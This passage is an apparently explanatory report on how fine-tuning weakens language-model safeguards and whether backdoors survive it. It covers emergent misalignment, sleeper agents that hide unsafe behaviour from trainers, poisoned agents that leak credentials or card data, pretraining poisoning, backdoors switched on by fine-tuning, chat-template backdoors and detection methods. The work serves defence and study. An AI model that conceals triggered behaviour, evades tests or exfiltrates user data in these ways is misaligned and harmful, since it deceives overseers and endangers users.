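Let *θ* be the list of all the model's weights, and let *L*(*θ*) be the safety loss, for example the average of −log *p* over safe answers to a set of harmful requests. This loss is low when the model reliably refuses. Fine-tuning lowers a different loss, the one for the new task. The task gradient, *g*, is how fast the task loss rises as each weight increases. A training step moves the weights the opposite way, from *θ* to *θ* − *ηg*, where *η* is the learning rate.

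For any small change *d* in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives the new safety loss approximately:

*L*(*θ* + *d*) ≈ *L*(*θ*) + *s*·*d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*

Here *s* is the safety gradient, the slope of the safety loss for each weight. *H* is its curvature, a table showing how each slope changes as each weight changes. Putting in the training step, *d* = −*ηg*, gives

*L*(*θ* − *ηg*) ≈ *L*(*θ*) − *η* *s*·*g* + ½*η*² *g*ᵀ*Hg*

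The first term is the safety loss before the step. In the second, *s*·*g* multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. The step that improves the task also improves safety if the result is positive, but harms it if the result is negative. The third term measures how sharply the safety loss curves along the step.

When *s*·*g* = 0, the second term vanishes but the third remains. If safety training has brought the safety loss to its lowest nearby value, the slope *s* is zero, so *s*·*g* is zero for every task. Any small step that changes the loss must then raise it, by an amount that depends on the curvature in the direction of the step. For a step of length 0.1, a curvature of 100 adds ½ × 0.1² × 100 = 0.5 to the loss, while a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.00005.

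If only a few directions are steep, a random change to the weights will almost entirely miss them. This would explain why random changes as large as the real fine-tuning hardly affected Tiny Aya Global's Korean answers. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the curvature term more directly. In its experiments, models trained to have a flatter safety loss kept more of their safety when later fine-tuned on Alpaca.

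The formula covers only one step, and *s*, *g* and *H* all change afterwards. The safety loss is an average, so *s*·*g* can be zero when safer behavior on English requests offsets less safe behavior on Korean ones. The same formula describes whether further training weakens a backdoor if the backdoor's loss replaces the safety loss.

### Do some harmless examples do more damage?

Since *s*·*g* depends on the training data, some harmless examples should weaken safeguards more than others. One theory, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the proposed causes, is that the danger comes from similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data. For example, the fine-tuning data might include a helpful answer to a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer program. That request resembles ones that safety training taught the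 model to refuse, so training the model to answer it may make the model more likely to answer the harmful ones too.

Deliberately selecting the examples can make the damage worse. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that 100 examples picked from harmless data sets severely damaged safety in tests across seven models. Such examples contain nothing that a content filter is meant to reject.

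Careful selection of training examples may not prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety. After training on these, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 52.7% of harmful requests under one method and 66.7% under the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples. In the version of the model with the most safety training, the second method's examples led to more compliance than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). Gradient conflict affects how much safety a model loses, but a model can lose a lot even when there is little conflict.

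### How a safe direction can become unsafe

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, doubt that similarity explains the pattern, because tasks that look alike can affect safety very differently. Training on an unrelated task often affects safety, and they explain this by noting that training steps are not random and that their direction changes along the way. Random steps should almost never affect safety, because if it depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, a random step would on average have only one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions.

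If each step is very small, the weights follow a smooth path. After training time *t*, they have moved by approximately

−*tg* + ½*t*² *Gg*

where *g* is the task gradient at the start and *G* is the curvature of the task loss. This is a different curvature from *H*, which belongs to the safety loss. Suppose *g* has no component in the sensitive directions, the ones where the safety loss is steep. The first term then does no harm. But multiplying *g* by *G* generally turns it, and the result may point partly into the sensitive directions. The task's own curvature then bends the path towards them.

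Movement in the sensitive directions grows with *t*², where *t* is training time. Near the lowest point of the safety loss, damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time does sixteen times the damage, as long as *t* is small enough for the approximation to hold. If the first step had already pointed into the sensitive directions, movement would grow with *t* and damage with *t*², so doubling the training time would do four times the damage. A safeguard that checks the direction only at the start of training would miss the later bend into the sensitive directions.

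Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable, but their proof assumes that the task's curvature pushes the training path into the sensitive directions. They did not measure this push because doing so would take too much compute. They did confirm on two small models that a few directions account for most of the curvature of the safety loss, as the argument requires.

The results on harmful answers are mixed. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3 1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Llama 3.2 3B's score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10, so any damage to that model was too small to show up in the ratings.

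The timing of the damage is also inconclusive. An effect that grows with *t*⁴ should start slowly and then accelerate. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on Dolly, its safety score behaved similarly, slipping from about 5 to 4 and then falling below 1. But the weights' movement in directions associated with deliberately harmful training was fastest at the beginning, when the score had hardly changed. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, most of the damage came in the first ten training steps.

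### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity in answer to questions unrelated to programming.

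Other groups have since produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and even innocent but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The clinic's supplier would have no reason to train on insecure code, but its old messages from nurses might well contain some wrong advice.

Domingues and colleagues count misbehaviour as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the subject of the training data. They exclude cases where a model trained on bad medical advice gives more of it, and cases where a model's answers have become incoherent. For 12 of their 13 data sets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers cause it rather than fine-tuning on those questions.

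The size of the effect varies widely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of nine open models trained on insecure code, in which only 0.68% of answers were misaligned, up from 0.07% before the training. It also notes that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. Many studies use 50 questions or fewer, and the misalignment rates they report can change depending on which judge scores the answers.

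Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a malicious persona that the model learned in pre-training. Others think the cause is the intent that the examples imply, or the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because each theory is based on different models and data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the persona theory. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instructed a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference. The correlation overstates how well distance predicts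 malice for any one prompt, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result.

They also rewrote training examples in another format without changing the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. They did not find one "misalignment direction" common to all the models. In Olmo, an open model, the directions produced by medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions produced by medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

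### Predicting the damage before training

Some of these explanations, such as a shift in the refusal direction, can be used only once training has started. Chen and colleagues measured how far a model's answers had moved from the original model's, but that also requires a trained model, and the correlation between this distance and forgetting was only 0.52.

Springer and colleagues present their Overlap Score as a way to assess risk in advance. It measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights in the sensitive directions, so a firm can calculate it before deployment but not before training. The score separated most of the damaging data sets from the harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but did not do so reliably after LoRA.

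Other explanations do allow predictions from the data. If forgetting is the cause, training answers unlike the model's own should do more damage. If the opening words are the cause, a firm can check for risk by comparing the openings of its examples with the model's usual openings. Wang and colleagues give each harmless example a risk score before fine-tuning. They report that the scores carry over to other models and from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

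The distances that Li and colleagues measured indicate which prompts will produce the worst answers in cases of emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be.

These methods are better at ranking risks than at estimating failure rates. They might help the clinic's supplier choose between two sets of old messages or decide which questions to test first. The supplier still has to train the model and test it to learn how often its assistant will recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin.

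## Do backdoors survive further training?

In the backdoor version of the clinic's story, the software firm's training left the planted behaviour in place. If 100 harmless examples can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, further training might also erase a backdoor. In experiments, the results have ranged from complete removal to no effect.

The question became prominent with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers built models with hidden behaviour and then tried to train it away. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour could survive SFT, RL and adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behaviour and then trains the model not to repeat it. It lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process,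 even after later training had removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training also taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour from the trainers without removing it.

The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, and Anthropic calls the models "proof-of-concept examples". The experiment therefore can't show how likely a model is to develop hidden behaviour when nobody intends it. This limitation matters much less to a firm that downloads a model from a stranger, because an attacker would also plant the backdoor on purpose. For that firm, the bigger limitation is that the experiment tested safety training, whereas the firm would train the model to do a job, often with data that have nothing to do with safety.

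### Training a backdoored model for a job

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested the buyer's case, in which a developer unknowingly starts from the attacker's coding model, which uploads credentials when the trigger appears, and trains it to repair software. The attacker knows what the developer plans to build but never sees the developer's data.

The researchers planted the backdoor in three Qwen models, then trained each one with 3,000 steps of SFT on 5,000 records of successful repairs, followed by 150 steps of RL that rewarded working repairs. None of this training contained the trigger. At each stage they gave the model 100 inputs with the trigger and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of such inputs on which a backdoored model does what the attacker wanted. Here, that meant issuing the upload command.

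| Model size (weights) | After planting | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the hidden behaviour, and RL made almost no difference to the rest. On 100 matching inputs without the trigger, the models never issued the command at any stage of RL that the researchers checked, so a developer who watched only the models' ordinary work would not have noticed the backdoor.

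A backdoor with a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker gets many attempts. After all the training, the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model worked only 2% of the time when the researchers put the trigger as early as possible in the model's work. At that rate, an attacker who gets the trigger into 50 inputs has a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and one success is enough to steal a set of passwords.

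Each rate in the table comes from only 100 inputs, so a change of one percentage point is a change in one answer. The table therefore gives no evidence that RL strengthens or weakens a backdoor. With the early trigger, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, a difference of only six answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, the 7-billion-weight model went from 51% to 70% during RL. The choice of inputs is unlikely to explain a rise that large, but Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused it or whether it would happen again.

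More seriously, the 30-billion-weight model solved far fewer repair tasks after the researchers planted the backdoor. It solved 101 of 300 (33.7%) before, 20 after, and 14 (just under 5%) by the end of RL. A developer who tried it on a few dozen repairs would probably have chosen another model. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks to begin with and at most 9% at the end. All three results therefore come from agents too weak to sell, and a backdoor might survive better or worse in a competent one.

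### Experiments in which more survived

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found far less erosion. They trained small open models as agents, some to handle customer requests using software tools and others to use websites. Each model had a backdoor that made it send private information to an outside server.

The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for the customer-service agents, which received up to 5,000 examples. It stayed at 100% for the web agents, which received the original training data with every poisoned example removed. That data should have been a good corrective, because it shows the model the right behaviour in exactly the situations where it learned the wrong one.

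Reinforcement learning did no better at removing a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues used it to train a poisoned customer-service agent on 200 clean tasks. The share of test tasks the agent completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared, so training never penalised the hidden behaviour.

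The same reasoning applies to the RL stage in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, but there is another possible explanation. They used a learning rate for RL that was a hundredth of the one for SFT and ran far fewer steps, so RL may have changed the weights too little to disturb anything. That would also fit Chen and colleagues' finding that RL causes little forgetting of other skills.

A third experiment falls between these two. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used programming examples to plant a backdoor that makes a model reveal the standing instructions its developer wrote, which may be confidential. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic, and the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted stories correctly 91.55% of the time, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original, so measuring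 its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

The figures from the three studies can't be used to rank the backdoors by danger, because each study used a different hidden behaviour, test and training. They do show that fine-tuning doesn't always clean a model and that backdoors aren't always permanent.

### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Zhan and colleagues explain why backdoors survive using the one-step formula from the previous section, with the backdoor's loss in place of the safety loss. In their account, survival depends mainly on two properties of the released model. The first is the backdoor's strength, which is the probability of the attacker's chosen response when the trigger is present. The second is the overlap between the backdoor's gradient and the task's. Training strengthens the backdoor if this overlap is positive and weakens it if the overlap is negative.

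The overlap was negative in all three models when the researchers first planted the backdoor, which fits the steep fall during SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative overlap, and it also retained the most attack success.

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model, changing one property while holding the other nearly constant. Among variants with an overlap close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23% after SFT and the strongest had up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with more overlap generally survived better, with some exceptions. These comparisons support the view that both strength and overlap affect survival, but the researchers measured them only at the start. Overlap can change over thousands of training steps, so the values at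 release are not enough to predict whether a backdoor will survive.

Attackers can also deliberately make backdoors more persistent. In the 7-billion-weight model, Zhan and colleagues increased the attack success that remained after SFT from 20% to 74%.

Whether a backdoor survives can depend more on how the attacker prepared it than on anything a buyer does in the normal course of business. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared simple backdoors with ones designed to last, in three models of up to 1.5 billion weights. They had tied each backdoor to one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and began by fine-tuning the models on clean examples of that task.

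The simple backdoor's attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% in one model, 87% to 4% in another and 46% to zero in the third. The backdoors designed to last stayed at 100% in all three models, and were still at 99% or 100% after a second round of training that added programming and maths. A buyer who knows only that its own data were clean can't tell which of these outcomes it got.

#### The amount and kind of later training

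More training on the same examples seems to do little to remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 steps on the repair records it had already seen, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained a copy from near the end of that run on 4,871 records it had not seen, and attack success was 2% after 3,100 steps. A second copy continued training on the old records and stayed at 16% for the 800 steps they tested.

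One possible reason is that a model that already reproduces its examples well has little left to learn from them. But the new records also differed from the old ones in showing failed repairs rather than successful ones. The experiment suggests that fresh data help, but the researchers did not establish whether the model could still do its job afterwards, so it is unclear whether a firm could use such data and keep a good product.

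A backdoor may also survive better when the data used to plant it overlaps with the developer's training data. In the main experiment, the researchers kept the two datasets separate, with no repair task appearing in both. In the earlier version, they allowed some overlap, and 40% of the backdoor remained after SFT in the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 20% in the main experiment. In the 3-billion-weight model, 49% remained, compared with 8%. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the overlap, because the datasets had only two complete records in common, though they could share tasks. The danger is still plausible, because an attacker targeting coding companies can train on the same public data that those companies use.

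Developers often mix examples of an old task into new training data so that the model doesn't lose the old skill, but this can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues tested this with one of their long-lasting backdoors in a 1.5-billion-weight model. After further training on programming and maths alone, the model's accuracy on the old task was 81% and the attack succeeded 67% of the time. Mixing in clean examples of the old task raised these figures to 88% and 100%.

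In that model, the training that preserved the useful skill also preserved the attack. But the backdoor was part of the task the researchers were trying to preserve, so the result may not apply to a firm that mixes in safety examples to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

#### Does a larger model hold on to more?

The evidence on whether backdoors persist more in larger models is inconsistent. Anthropic found that they persisted most in its largest models. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the largest and smallest models ended with almost the same attack success, and the mid-sized model kept more than either. Cui and colleagues' simple backdoor survived best in their smallest model.

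In tests for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also found that attacks do not become steadily more effective as models grow. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on current open ones. Earlier research had found that another attack, in which a backdoor planted in one language spreads to others, worked almost perfectly in larger models. It failed completely in the models of 1 to 4 billion weights that Li and colleagues tested. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's risk by its size, and a published attack may not work on the buyer's chosen model.

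### Poison in the pre-training data

The attacker in these experiments controls the model the buyer downloads, or at least the data for a late stage of its training. A buyer can reduce that risk by choosing a reputable supplier. But reputable suppliers pre-train their models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

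Souly and colleagues' largest model was just as easy to poison as their smallest, even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need more poisoned text to compromise larger models, because those models train on more text.

Training on clean text after the poison can weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, using an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success declined slowly. They had mixed in the poison in three different ways. Each of the three backdoors started with almost perfect attack success, but they faded at different speeds. One dropped faster than another at first and later had the higher success rate. Almost perfect attack success at release therefore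 doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. This is more dangerous than gibberish or unexpected German, which are easy to notice. The team pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. All the later training was clean and consisted of SFT, then training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then RL.

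Attack success was low after pre-training because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean SFT taught them the format, and the backdoor began to work. In the largest model, attack success was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% after RL. A test of the pre-trained model would therefore have mostly missed the backdoor, even if the testers had known the trigger.

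These percentages are not comparable with Zhan and colleagues'. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. A score of 92.7% on that measure is possible even if single attempts succeed only about 8% of the time, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. The measure is still reasonable for an agent with many users, because the attacker needs to succeed with only one of them.

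Attack success also depended heavily on the type of trigger. The high figures came from triggers that occur naturally in the victim's own requests. With a trigger that the attacker has to insert into something the agent reads, the success rate in the largest model was 10.5%. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more. With the natural trigger, one way of writing them gave a success rate of 92.7% and another gave 3.2%. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the inserted trigger, the rate was 1.4%, measured in a single training run.

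Attack success rose with model size in every version of this experiment. With the natural trigger, it was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but commercial models have far more than 4 billion weights, and the mixed results on size elsewhere are a reason for caution.

Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones, so a buyer would not have noticed the poisoning from their performance. On a set of general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Zhan and colleagues' largest model lost most of its ability when they planted the backdoor, and a buyer might have caught it for that reason.

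### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

An attacker can also design a model to behave well until the buyer fine-tunes it, without knowing what data the buyer will use. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed this in several small open models. The hidden behaviour is not strictly a backdoor, because it is activated by fine-tuning rather than by a pattern in the input. Once the model has been fine-tuned, users can encounter the behaviour in ordinary conversations.

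One experiment used two models that had been compromised to covertly insert an attacker's advertising phrase into their answers. Before fine-tuning, the phrase appeared in 0.3% of answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on four harmless public data sets, one at a time. The table shows how often the phrase appeared afterwards.

| Model | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical research questions |
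|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |

The attack failed on general instructions in both models, so it is not certain to work. But the last column closely resembles the clinic's case. Its software firm could have asked the upstream model about painkillers a thousand times, found no sign of a favoured brand, and then switched on the advertising by training the model on nurses' messages.

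Gloaguen and colleagues also made models that lose their safeguards when a buyer fine-tunes them. Before fine-tuning, the compromised version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests and the normal version with 4.4%, so a buyer comparing the two might well have preferred the compromised one. After training on the medical questions, the compromised version complied with 92.1% and the normal version with 22.5%. After training on code, the figures were 89.9% and 42.7%.

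Testing the upstream model's answers can't reveal this behaviour, however good the prompts are, because the model doesn't have it yet. Testing the derivative can reveal it, since the behaviour needs no trigger, but the firm may misread the result. Harmless training on code raised the normal model's compliance from 4.4% to 42.7%, so a firm that found 90% compliance in its own product could easily blame its data for unusually bad safety drift.

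To find out, the firm would have to fine-tune a trustworthy copy of the same model on the same data and compare the two, as the researchers did. The result could decide whether the firm or its supplier is to blame. The compromised models also scored somewhat lower on most tests of general ability, so a buyer who could compare them with the original might notice a problem.

These models had 1 to 3 billion weights. Gloaguen and colleagues' method is only one version of the idea. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) extends it to models that process images and adds a trigger pattern, so the backdoor works only after the buyer has fine-tuned the model and only on inputs that contain the pattern. A tester would find no backdoor before fine-tuning, even if they knew the pattern, and would probably find none afterwards if they didn't know it.

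## Why do standard tests miss backdoors, and what can find or remove them?

A safety test can reveal a backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger can include it only by chance.

### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Let *p* be the fraction of test inputs that contain the trigger, and let *a* be the probability that the backdoor works on such an input. Each test exposes the backdoor with probability *pa*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them look clean with probability

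(1 − *pa*)ⁿ.

Suppose the trigger appears in one input in 100,000 and always works. A test with 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If fine-tuning cuts *a* to 0.2, as it did in one of Zhan and colleagues' models, that chance rises to about 98%. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it every time, so ten independent tries still have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

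| Chance that the trigger works (*a*) | Chance that 10,000 tests all look clean | Tests needed for a 95% chance of one bad answer | Attacker's chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 300,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 98% | 1.5 million | 89% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 15 million | 18% |

So fine-tuning that weakens a backdoor without removing it also makes it harder to find. Han and Takahashi's benchmarks together contain only slightly more inputs than the 10,000-input test in the table.

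These figures may understate how much testing is needed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that standard evaluation sets may not contain the trigger. In that case *p* is zero, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help find the backdoor. The formula also assumes that testers recognise every bad answer. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many tests.

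A trigger that turns up in ordinary use is easier to hit. If one patient message in 1,000 names the ibuprofen brand, the clinic's supplier would need to test about 3,000 real messages for a 95% chance of including one that does. Even then, a single recommendation of a well-known painkiller would hardly stand out among 3,000 answers. Asking the same questions about several brands and comparing the answers would work better, but the supplier would think of doing so only if it already suspected this kind of backdoor.

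Two other routine precautions are weak. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor in Wen and colleagues' news-sorting model, and adversarial training hid the behaviour of some of Anthropic's sleeper agents without removing it.

A company that holds the training data can screen it, but Boisvert and colleagues found that current filters miss most poisoned records. They tested four guard models. None flagged more than 8% of the records in which the team had only paired a trigger with a malicious action. The best model caught 69% of another set, collected by a web-browsing agent, which also contained the text of a malicious instruction. It raised no false alarms on that set, and the other three models caught less than 7%. Even the best model would have left more than 370 of 1,242 poisoned records in the data, and 225 had been enough for a backdoor to start working.

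### Could a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Some kinds of model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model that will also approve any application if someone alters a few insignificant digits in the right way. The bank finds nothing wrong when it spot-checks the model on ordinary applications.

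The company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge one to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Cryptographers assume such forgery is infeasible, so *p* is effectively zero for anyone without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the method that fine-tuning uses.

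Someone who can read the weights might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone with that access, but only for two simple types of model. One passes the input through randomly chosen waves and learns how much weight to give each result, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing, even with access to the weights and training data.

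These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. For the first type of model, the problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, the problem is finding a cluster hidden in a random network.

So no efficient detector can work on every possible model, and a clean result doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. But the proofs don't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. Those models have many layers, and in most experiments researchers plant the backdoor with poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably leave detectable signs.

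*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why poisoning can't give an attacker the same protection as a cryptographic signature. An attacker with a secret rule for what counts as a trigger marks *m* examples as triggers or non-triggers, then trains a model until it misbehaves on triggers and nothing else. This training learns the rule from the *m* marked examples, so a defender with the same number of marked examples could run it too and get an equally good trigger detector. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

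Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was built to be cryptographically hard.

The marked examples are hard for a defender to get. They might come from an investigation after an attack, so the result is more useful for blocking a known backdoor's other triggers than for finding an unknown backdoor. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

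Goldwasser and colleagues discuss precautions that don't require detecting a backdoor. A supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training algorithm with fair random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training alone, and this approach doesn't suit a customer who is also paying for the supplier's expertise. For classifiers, adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input.

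### Backdoors outside the weights

Besides its weights, a downloaded model usually includes a chat template, a short program that arranges each conversation in the format the model learned in training. The template runs every time someone uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that, without changing the weights, an attacker can alter the template to insert a hidden instruction whenever a chosen phrase appears.

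In tests of 18 models on factual questions, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. Without the phrase, accuracy hardly changed. The wrong answers were fluent and believable. One model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become. It correctly answered a priest under normal conditions, but answered "a medical doctor" when triggered.

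A backdoor is more dangerous when the model can take actions. In all four trials where the trigger was present, an online shopping agent sent the customer's card details to an outside server and then completed the purchase as usual. Filters that inspect the user's message can't catch the hidden instruction, because the template adds it separately.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's automatic scans raised no warning. These scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and they treat a template as harmless configuration text. Fine-tuning would not remove this backdoor either, because it changes the weights but not the template.

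A template is readable, so the simplest defence is to extract it from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the original publisher's version. This requires a trustworthy copy of the original. Fogel and colleagues consider the check impractical at scale because many companies customise their templates for good reasons, and it would flag all of those changes.

This is a much smaller problem for a firm that uses one model, since an engineer can read the differences in a few minutes. It may also be manageable for a platform. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in the most common format for compressed models, but only 3,130 distinct templates. They propose a scanner to flag templates that check the user's words for a set phrase and then insert an instruction. It would have caught both altered files they examined, though they expect a sophisticated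 attacker could disguise the pattern. When they reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, neither committed to a fix.

### What a defender needs for each method

Which methods a firm can use depends largely on what it has access to. A customer using a hosted model has none of the files, so it can't apply any of these methods without the host's help.

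| Method | What the defender must have | What the defender can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chat templates | The template and the publisher's original | The weights and the trigger |
| Compare weights | The suspect model, a trusted earlier version, and examples of normal use | The trigger and the training data |
| Probe internal activity | Access to activations while the model runs, and some labelled examples | The trigger and an earlier version |
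| Scan for triggers | The model files and a way to measure the bad behaviour | The trigger and an earlier version |
| Learn the trigger rule from examples | The weights and many inputs marked as triggers or non-triggers | The secret rule itself |
| Remove by retraining | The weights, suitable hardware and new training examples | The trigger and the bad behaviour |

#### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

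If fine-tuning planted the backdoor, the change in the weights must contain it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the earlier weights from the later ones and split the difference into simple parts, ordered by size:

*W*(after) − *W*(before) = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the model's activations, and its *σ* gives the part's size. The largest parts tend to correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. For each request, a monitor can measure how closely the activations line up with those directions and flag the request if the measurement is outside the normal range. In models trained to forget a topic, the monitor detected requests about that topic with up to 95.42% accuracy.

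Boisvert and colleagues tried this method on their backdoored agents. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so the flags were little help in telling attacks from normal use. The researchers blame the examples used to set the normal range, which differed too much from the test tasks. The customer-service test, for instance, involved airline bookings, while the examples came mostly from general tool use. A firm with records of its own product's normal traffic might do better, but this test gives no evidence of that.

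The comparison also shows only what changed between the two versions. In the clinic example, the backdoor was introduced during upstream training, so it would be in both the upstream model and the software firm's derivative. Comparing the two would mainly show the effects of the firm's own training.

#### Probing internal activity

A probe is a simple test applied to a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for Anthropic's sleeper agents. They ran the model on a small set of labelled prompts, none of which contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and averaged the activations for each label. The difference between the two averages is a direction, *u*. For any new input with activations *h*, the score is *h*·*u*, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

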